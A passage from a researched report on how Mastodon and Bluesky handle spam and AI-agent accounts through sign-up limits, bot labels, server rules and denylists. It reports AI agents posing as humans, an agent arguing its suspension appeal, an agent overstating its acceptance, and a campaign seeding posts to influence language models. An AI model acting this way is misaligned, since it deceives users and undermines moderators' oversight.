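Some servers use account age as a simpler test. The agent that emailed Schneier said the server lemmy.world had deleted one of its posts because its account was less than seven days old. If accounts survive for 10 days and cannot post for the first seven, the spammer in the example gets 300 posts from each instead of 1,000, and the cost rises to about $0.0017 a post. This assumes that moderators remove silent accounts as quickly as active ones, which is unlikely.

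### Slow campaigns

Most of these limits work best against rapid activity. IFTAS warns that they do not catch the handful of new accounts that Portal Kombat creates on each server every day. Bluesky allows more than 25,000 new accounts a day from one internet address.

The cost formula gives a similar result. Suppose each account costs $0.50, posts five times a day and survives for 100 days because nobody notices it. Each post costs:

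$0.50 ÷ (5 × 100) = $0.001

This is only twice the cost of the flood in the first example. A cap of 10 posts a day would have no effect, because the account never reaches it. Either a $5 fee or removing the account after 10 days would raise the cost to $0.01 a post.

Even the $5 fee might not deter a state. IFTAS has counted more than 2,500 of the operation's accounts on 180 Mastodon servers, about 14 on each. Those accounts would have cost at least $1,250 at $0.50 each, or $12,500 at $5 each. An operation that wants to influence language models also has no sales revenue to weigh against the fees, so there is no obvious price at which it would stop.

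Faster removal looks more promising, but moderators first have to find the accounts. IFTAS reported each account it found, and hosts had suspended roughly 60% of them, leaving about 1,000 online. IFTAS did not say how long the suspended accounts had lasted before suspension. With that figure, one could estimate what the operation's posts cost.

#### IFTAS's advice to PDS administrators

In its warning of 5 December 2026, IFTAS recommends several measures to AT Protocol hosts:

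- Check whether the server appears on IFTAS's tracking list, and compare its accounts with the operation's known usernames and profile biographies.
- Refuse accounts that use temporary email addresses, or hold them for review.
- Require an invite code, or close registration if nobody is monitoring the server.
- Add a CAPTCHA to the sign-up process.
- Read AT Protocol's guidance on preventing spam, and warn other administrators.

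Requiring invite codes or closing registration is probably the best option for a neglected server, because both work without anyone monitoring it. Either measure would have kept almost all of the 223 fake accounts off Post-X Society's server.

Comparing usernames and biographies is well suited to detecting a slow campaign, because it works equally well on one account or a thousand. It will miss new accounts once the campaign's operators change their templates.

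An add-on can supply the CAPTCHA instead of the standard PDS software. Bailey Townsend's PDS Gatekeeper, described on longform.social, requires one to create an account. IFTAS's other advice has few drawbacks, but a CAPTCHA has the same drawbacks for blind users on a PDS as on Mastodon.

A slow campaign also gives moderators time to read each application. If an application takes two minutes to check, five a day take 10 minutes, whereas 1,000 would take more than 33 hours. An administrator can therefore use a rate limit to keep the number of applications manageable, and manually review those that get through.

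### Mastodon's new sign-up process

In the September 2026 notice that Spiegel reproduced, Mastodon's engineers warned that a fix for the "Boom Protocol" wave might break sign-up from existing apps. Mastodon has since released part of that fix.

Before version 5.0, a Mastodon app could create an account by sending the applicant's details to the server's API in a single request. According to *Mastodon 5.0 for Developers* (Mastodon, 2026), attackers had recently abused this method, and few apps had ever used it. Version 5.0 deprecates it, meaning developers should stop using it, and introduces a replacement based on OAuth.

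With the new process, an app sends the applicant to the server's authorisation page, where they can create an account before returning to the app. If an app already uses OAuth for logins, its developers need to add only one parameter to the request. They also have to handle accounts that are not ready, for instance because the applicant has not confirmed an email address. The change should therefore cause less disruption than the engineers feared in September.

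Mastodon (2026) released version 5.0 on 2 December, but the old route remains. According to Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the notes for the November test version, Mastodon will remove it in a later version. Even then, servers will keep it for as long as they run older software.

Removing the old route will make it harder for simple scripts to send direct requests and let the server put its checks on a page that every new applicant has to use. It will not keep out an agent that can operate a web browser. PDS Gatekeeper has a similar option for AT Protocol hosts. Its documentation, *Microservice to bring 2FA to self hosted PDSes*, describes a setting that reserves the direct route for people moving existing accounts and sends new applicants to a sign-up page. The documentation recommends protecting that page with a CAPTCHA if the host does not require invite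 codes.

Mastodon 5.0 also shows moderators which app an applicant used to register, according to Releasebot. This could help them recognise a wave of applications from the same program. Another new setting delays the confirmation email until a moderator has approved the account, so a server under attack does not send thousands of emails to addresses spammers have entered. But Mastodon's CAPTCHA is part of email confirmation, so on a server that uses both, applicants would see the CAPTCHA only after a moderator had read their applications, and it would not shorten the queue.

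In smaller updates in October and November, Mastodon corrected how its rate limits handle email addresses and stopped an invitation from becoming usable again when someone who had used it deleted their account. It also began emailing a security check when someone logs in after a long absence. This check could protect some dormant accounts from the kind of password theft behind October's spam, but it doesn't affect new registrations.

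## Rules, labels and blocks for automated accounts

An agent's operator can label its account as automated, other users can block it, and whoever runs the server can remove it. Moderators and users who want to treat agents differently from people need to know which accounts are agents, and a label is the easiest way to tell.

### Labels that operators set

On Mastodon, an operator can tick "This is an automated account" when editing the account's profile, which then displays the word "Automated". Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?*, a guide for new users, says it is polite to label any account that no person monitors. It describes the label as a good sign, because bad bots usually try to pass for people.

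Other servers receive the label with the account's public data, so their users can see it too. Hiding every labelled account is harder. In *Policy on bot accounts*, Ammar (2025) asked fellow members of the server social.coop whether they needed rules for bots. One member, Paul Southworth, called bots "noise getting in the way of the humans I want to see" but would have preferred to filter them all out rather than ban them. Mastodon had no such filter at the time. It does let users filter posts by hashtag, and the server Hachyderm requires nearly all its bots to add #hachybots to every post, but filtering that hashtag only helps with Hachyderm's own bots.

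On Bluesky, the label is an entry in the account's public profile record, where any app or moderation tool can read it. AT Protocol's tutorial includes a short function that adds the entry, and a developer needs to run it only once. Since March 2026, operators have also been able to label an account in the Bluesky app without writing code, according to Bluesky Directory's *Issue 70* (2026). The app shows the label on posts as well as on the profile, so readers can see it without opening the profile.

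### When an operator leaves the label off

Neither network's software checks whether an unlabelled account is automated, so an operator who omits the label faces no automatic penalty. Another user may notice and ask the operator to add it. In April 2026, astral100, a labelled AI agent on Bluesky, described what happened when a user called surfdude29 asked several undisclosed bots to add the label. Askew-AI's operator did so within hours. Two other accounts stayed unlabelled: Promptslinger, which posted about 142 times a day, and Alexavee.me, which presented itself as a person who had been invented and had more than 5,000 followers.

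surfdude29 had downloaded both accounts' full public records and searched them for signs of automation. In 58% of Promptslinger's 3,265 posts, the account liked a post, followed its author and replied, all within the same second. Alexavee.me's posts clustered between six and ten seconds past the minute, which is what one would expect if a timer started on the minute and a model then took a few seconds to write. This is much better evidence than irregular posting times alone, since people do not perform three actions in a second over and over again. However, an operator could hide both patterns by adding random delays. Bluesky's rate limits would not have caught Promptslinger, because 142 posts a day is about 1% of what they allow.

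Bluesky had not acted against either account when astral100 published its post, but it had suspended Amebo, a labelled bot that answered questions at a conference, on the bot's first day. Amebo's creator appealed and got no reply, though Bluesky later restored the account. astral100 concludes that the system punishes transparency. One unexplained suspension is weak evidence for this, because a new account that suddenly answers many people could set off a spam filter with or without a label. Operators who hear about Amebo may still decide that labelling is not worth the risk.

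In May 2026, astral100 reported that roughly 59% of the agents it had tracked used the label. The share among all agents is probably lower, because the count would miss unlabelled agents that pass for people.

The same post describes three accounts or groups of accounts for which the label did little good:

- A group of unlabelled accounts posed as friends, including a nurse and a co-parenting father, and chatted with one another. One of them sold AI-generated books.
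- Curation Lab had a label, but it posted formulaic criticism of artists' work every two minutes. Its website sold passes to a collection of digital tokens.
- ComradeClaw's biography disclosed that it was a bot, but the account had no label, so a tool that checks only for labels would have missed it.

Better instructions might persuade ComradeClaw's operator to add the label, but they would not persuade the bookseller, who profits from the deception. Curation Lab was accurately labelled but still bothered artists, who needed a rule about behaviour.

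astral100 has an interest in these arguments, as it acknowledges, because it was developing a service that would label accounts by what they do.

### Labels from independent services

Bluesky lets anyone run such a service, called a labeller. Its operator defines a set of labels. According to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, each definition specifies whether the app should hide a whole post, only its images or nothing, and whether to show a warning or a neutral notice. The labeller then attaches labels to accounts or individual posts. Users who subscribe to it can choose which labels they see. Turner explains in *How to use Bluesky Labellers* that they can also hide every post from accounts with a particular label.

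An account can be labelled without its owner's consent. Willison's *Private School Labeler on Bluesky* describes a labeller that shows which expensive private school a British public figure attended and what it now charges. Few of them would have volunteered this. A labeller could mark undisclosed agents in the same way, using evidence like surfdude29's, and the operators could not remove the labels.

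Only subscribers would see these labels, so most of the people Alexavee.me misled would probably never have seen a warning. Mistakes are a more serious problem, because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when agents are rare. A false alarm that only a moderator sees wastes a few minutes of their time, but a public label calling a person a bot could damage that person's reputation. A labeller should therefore publish its evidence and correct its mistakes quickly. "Posts 140 replies a day" is a safer label than "AI agent" because anyone can check it.

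### Server rules

Mastodon servers set their own rules for bots, which range from a complete ban on AI text to a few conditions about labelling. Astral.Camp's rules are among the strictest. Mastodon's *Community Standards*, which apply to mastodon.social and mastodon.online, prohibit accounts that mostly post AI content. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* allows bots that its moderators have verified, and the main conditions in tucson.social's *Automation Guidelines* are a label and a way to reach the owner. Rundle's *So you want to make a fediverse bot?* (2023) offers a voluntary code of conduct for developers on any server. The AT Protocol comes closest to open admission, as its official tutorial only recommends a label.

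| Source | Exact wording | What it means for a labelled AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Astral.Camp | "does not allow derivative/generative AI output in posts" | It cannot post |
| Mastodon, for its own two servers | "Accounts that primarily or exclusively post AI-generated content are prohibited" | It cannot have an account |
| Hachyderm | "All bot accounts must be verified with Hachyderm" | It can join after verification and reply when tagged |
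| tucson.social | "some way to contact them must be in the bot's bio" | It can join if its owner is reachable |
| Rundle | "Do not interact with other actors unless they have actively consented" | It can contact people who have opted in |
| AT Protocol | "bot accounts should identify themselves" | It can join, with or without the label |

Mastodon.social's ban lets a person share an occasional AI-generated picture if they disclose it, while Astral.Camp's ban forbids even that. Neither ban covers a scripted bot that posts earthquake readings, because its posts contain no AI output. The wording of mastodon.social's rule may soon change, because Kollmann announced that Mastodon would add service rules to its terms in December 2026.

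Hachyderm's rules mostly concern behaviour. A bot may reply to a post that tags it but not to posts that merely contain a keyword. It also must not answer every later message in a thread just because the app tags it automatically. That rule would stop the endless exchanges two agents can fall into. Hachyderm allows five automated posts a day unless its moderators grant an exception. At that rate, Void would have needed more than 16 years to publish its first 30,000 posts. The limit does not exempt replies, so a popular agent would probably need an exception to answer everyone who asked it something.

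Rundle's code is stricter about consent and counts follows, likes and reposts as contact. A person can consent by following the bot, sending it an agreed word or mentioning it with a particular phrase. Taken literally, the code means that if Ben tags an agent in an argument with Alice, the agent should answer Ben without mentioning Alice, because she has not consented. Rundle also asks developers to plan for shutting the bot down. If a bot that people rely on for storm warnings stops without notice, they may assume that the weather is fine.

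Bluesky is less open than the tutorial suggests. Its developer guidelines count as spam any automated interaction that sends a user a notification, including a reply. This would cover an agent's answer to a direct question, even though the company's advice for bots allows such answers. An operator cannot tell from these two documents how many replies Bluesky would tolerate.

Servers can also change their rules quickly. In December 2025, datasci.social's administrators responded to a few new accounts that posted automatically and often. Their *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025) still allowed automated posts if accounts used them "sparingly". Less than nine months later, the server announced that it would admit only humans.

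IFTAS offers little about agents that administrators could use as a model for their own rules. In July 2026, its library index listed no guidance on "agentic instances", meaning servers set up for AI agents. The closest text is in its *Example Federation Policies*, which suggests acting against servers known for "spam, bots, phishing, or platform manipulation". This wording does not distinguish a server full of labelled weather bots from one full of scammers.

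### Andy and the toot.wales appeal

The case of an agent called Andy shows how these differences work in practice. In *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, published in March 2026, Andy wrote that it had registered on a dozen Mastodon servers over a few weeks and had set the bot label. This is the only source for the case, and Andy's operator may have edited it.

mastodon.social suspended it with the explanation that the server "does not host generative AI accounts". Among the posts that the moderators cited was one in which Andy had told another user that it kept memory files and had an operator. Andy concluded that it had lost the account because it was honest. This is partly right, since the post made the moderators' decision easy. But the server would presumably have suspended an agent that hid what it was too, if the moderators had found out.

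According to its own list, Andy had confirmed that it could post on only one of its seven remaining servers, toot.wales, where nobody asked it any questions. Three others required a CAPTCHA it could not solve, and it could not log in to the other three. Andy still took its experience on toot.wales as evidence that the whole network was fairly welcoming, and wrote that most of the seven servers were fine with its presence. The list does not support this, because a server has not accepted an agent whose account is unusable, and its moderators may not even know that the agent tried to join.

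Even the acceptance at toot.wales may have meant only that no moderator had looked. In September 2026, the server's administrator, jaz (2026), complained of being "rules-lawyered" by an AI agent that had tried to create an account there. The agent appealed against its suspension, writing "I believe I was compliant with your policies". It listed four things the policy prohibited, including copying posts from elsewhere and automatically posting to hashtags, and said it had done none of them. Nothing in jaz's post suggests that this agent was Andy.

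The agent may have been right about the four prohibitions. jaz did not say which rule it had broken, and when rules list forbidden behaviour, people can argue that anything not listed is allowed. That argument is much harder to make against Mastodon's rule for its own servers, because the rule prohibits a type of account. Mastodon's standards also let it act against content that breaks no specific rule. This broad discretion makes it easier to refuse an agent, but gives people less protection from an unfair moderator.

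Mastodon's software limits how long such an argument can last. According to its documentation, a user can submit one appeal, within 20 days of the decision. This agent also used email, which has no such limit. An agent can write a long reply faster than a volunteer can read it, so a server could tell suspended users that it will consider only appeals submitted through the form.

### From suspending an account to blocking a server

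A suspension on Mastodon applies only to the server that imposes it. When mastodon.social suspended the account it hosted for Andy, Andy's account on toot.wales was unaffected and could be used to follow and mention people on mastodon.social. Mastodon.social's moderators could suspend that account too, but this would hide it only from their own users. Mastodon's standards prohibit ban evasion and allow action against people who have behaved badly elsewhere, but moderators first have to recognise the same agent under a new name.

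Moderators can also limit an account, which hides its posts from everyone on their server except its followers. This suits an agent that posts too often but has some willing readers. The agent then needs approval from anyone it tries to follow.

If many unwanted accounts come from the same server, an administrator can act against all of them at once. The mildest option blocks only images and other files. Limiting the server puts every account on it under the same restrictions as an individually limited account. The strongest option is defederation, which Mastodon calls suspending a server. It also removes every follow between the two servers.

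Suppose a server has 2,000 human members and one agent that pesters strangers. The server's members follow 3,000 accounts on a neighbouring server and have 2,000 followers there. If the neighbour's administrator defederates from the server, 5,000 follows disappear because of one account. Even if the server's own administrator removes the agent the next day and the neighbour lifts the block, the software does not restore them. People have to find and follow one another again, and many will not notice that a friend's posts have stopped arriving. Suspending only the agent's account would have broken no other connections.

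Defederation makes more sense when a server has few or no human members. In March, proprietor (2026), a moderator at the server wandering.shop, described two problems. Some spammers were renting space from AI-hosting services to set up servers of simple spambots, and people without bad intentions were releasing agents that joined conversations inappropriately. Blocking the spammers' servers deals with them and harms nobody else. The agents may share a server with ordinary people, and proprietor asked users to report them. In proprietor's view, even the agents labelled "Automated" were behaving like spammers, with "one or two notable exceptions".

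People on a blocked server can still view public posts on the server that blocked them, unless the administrator changes a setting. An agent could therefore keep collecting posts from a community that had blocked it, even though it could no longer reply there.

### Shared denylists

Few volunteers have time to investigate every new server, so many import lists of servers that others have blocked. IFTAS publishes several, including Do Not Interact, which contains servers that its reviewers have examined and consider a serious risk. Another covers abandoned and unmanaged servers. Before adding a server to this second list, IFTAS reports the spam accounts and waits seven days, then contacts the administrator and waits another seven before trying email. This gives a volunteer who has been away time to respond, but it also gives a spammer at least two weeks, long enough to finish a campaign and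 register a new domain.

A third list, CARIAD, is based on which servers other administrators have blocked. IFTAS offers it at three levels, containing servers blocked by at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the observed services. A combined file, Omnibus, includes the 51% list and both of the reviewed lists.

Administrators can agree to block a server for reasons other than spam. The CARIAD list includes threads.net, the address of Meta's social network, because many communities refuse to exchange posts with Meta. IFTAS warns administrators to make an exception if they want to stay in contact with people on Threads. An administrator who imported the list only to keep out spambots, and missed the warning, would cut members off from millions of ordinary users. Mastodon shows the list before importing it and lets the administrator deselect servers, but this check is easy to skip if software updates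 the list automatically.

Denylists also come too late to stop a server that appeared yesterday. In February 2025 the developer Gray (2025) predicted on a W3C mailing list that traffic from agents would lead to a "white list world", in which servers exchange posts only with those they have already approved. IFTAS has since moved in a similar direction. Its *Deprecation notice CARIAD Domain Observatory transition* (2026) reports a "rapid explosion of new domains" and argues for federation based on consent, with reputation data to help administrators decide whom to admit. An approved list would keep out almost all new spam servers, but also a group of friends who had just set up their first server, until enough administrators had heard of them.

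On Bluesky, users do much of the blocking themselves and share lists of accounts to block. *Open or Blocked Skies?*, a 2026 study co-authored by Gareth Tyson and Ignacio Castro, found that this happens on a far larger scale than the company's own moderation and affects the visibility of more than 90% of content. According to Queen Mary University of London's summary, being on these lists had relatively little effect on the blocked accounts' later behaviour. The study covered accounts in general, but an agent that posts on a timer seems even less likely than a person to change its behaviour in response to being blocked.

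### What users accept

Rules and blocks reflect what administrators and the most vocal users want, which may differ from what others think. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, researchers at Princeton University interviewed 20 people between June and August 2026, including developers, moderators and administrators as well as ordinary users. Four used only Mastodon, eight used only Bluesky and eight used both.

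Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered seven possible uses of generative AI. Four involved writing or illustrating a post: expanding bullet points, creating a picture, shortening a text and correcting its grammar. The other three involved summarising a feed, selecting posts for it and helping users explain what they wanted to see. The interviewer asked participants to think aloud and say what would change their minds.

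Few participants were simply for or against AI. The researchers grouped participants' concerns under the technology itself, how people introduce it to a community, and what they use it for. Concerns about the technology included energy use, unpaid training data and dependence on large companies. Concerns about its introduction included whether people could switch the AI off and whether anyone had asked the community first.

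A participant could accept one use of AI and reject another that was technically almost identical. One was happy for a model to shorten an announcement but not a post in which somebody had "poured out [their] heart". Another began with "AI bad!" and changed their view as they considered particular cases. Several accepted AI that helped people take part, for example by translating posts or describing pictures for blind users, but were wary of AI that took a person's place in a conversation. One feared a future of "LLMs talking to each other".

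These findings cannot show what share of users hold each view, because the sample was small and most participants had answered a public invitation. None of the seven scenarios involved an agent with its own account. Still, the participants' reasons suggest which agents people would object to least. An agent that describes pictures on request would satisfy many of their conditions. An agent that joins conversations uninvited, even if it is labelled, takes a person's place in the way that several participants disliked.

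### The reaction to Attie

Bluesky's AI app Attie, which builds feeds from written requests, drew a much more hostile reaction than the interviews might suggest. Jay Graber announced it in March 2026 on Graber's blog, The Liquid Frontier, acknowledging that AI-generated content was making social networks noisier but arguing that an open protocol could let people use AI to find what they wanted. Attie was a separate app, and using it was "entirely your choice".

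Within days, 125,000 users had blocked Attie's account, according to a Mashable report quoted in beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. By the end of March about 141,000 had done so, according to ForkLog's *Bluesky's AI Service Ranks High in Platform Blocks*, and only the US vice-president, JD Vance, had been blocked by more users. Attie had 1,500 followers.

Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, attributed the hostility to "what appears to be the vast majority" of Bluesky's users. The 141,000 blocks alone do not show this, since they came from roughly one in 300 of the platform's 43.2 million or so registered users at the time. The proportion of active users was certainly higher, but most people who dislike a product never block its account, and people who don't mind it mostly stay silent.

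Blocking Attie's account was also mainly a protest. It stopped the account from replying to the people who blocked it, but Attie is a tool for reading, and any program can still read public posts on the AT Protocol. The Princeton researchers suggest several possible objections. Attie used a model from Anthropic, a large AI company, and users may have been unsure what Attie did with their posts. Bluesky also already had custom feeds, so some people may have seen no need for Attie. Calling the users "anti-AI" doesn't identify any of these objections, which Bluesky could address separately, for instance by offering a choice of models or letting people exclude their posts.

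The argument resumed in October 2026, when Bluesky released an update to Attie. Users dug up posts from 2025 in which the company had mocked others for adding unwanted AI features. In the essay *On Attie, atproto, and AI*, dame.is accepts that those posts look hypocritical but defends the use of AI on the network. The developer, who has built apps there full-time for two years, believes that Bluesky's plan for an open network of many apps would probably have failed without AI coding tools. Bluesky's chief executive, Toni Schneider, said in October that the protocol had passed 1,000 apps in daily use and that the number was growing by 20% a month.

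That is a good argument for letting developers write software with AI, but it does not show that people should have to share their conversations with agents. Someone can use an app that an AI tool helped to build and still want every reply in it to come from a person. The builders of labelled agents have a separate reason to object to a general ban, which removes their agents along with the spammers even though these agents answer questions, disclose what they are and cause little trouble if they wait for an invitation. Justin du Coeur, another member of social.coop, made a similar point about automated accounts that bring in posts from Bluesky or photographs from NASA, which some members choose to follow. Du Coeur wanted moderators to judge what an account does, partly because it is hard to tell a bot from a person.

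A community that wants human company does not have to show that a particular agent is harmful before excluding it. People may reasonably join a small server because its members are human, just as they might join a club for local residents, and even a well-behaved agent would change what they joined. On Mastodon, such a community can exclude agents from its own server while other servers admit them. It has less control over agents' replies from other servers, so rules on contact matter even between servers that disagree about whether agents should have accounts. One Mastodon administrator in the Princeton study wanted people to be able to signal whether AI systems may use their posts, and to interact with others whose preferences were compatible. A similar signal for replies would let one member refuse all agents while another on the same server continued to ask them questions.
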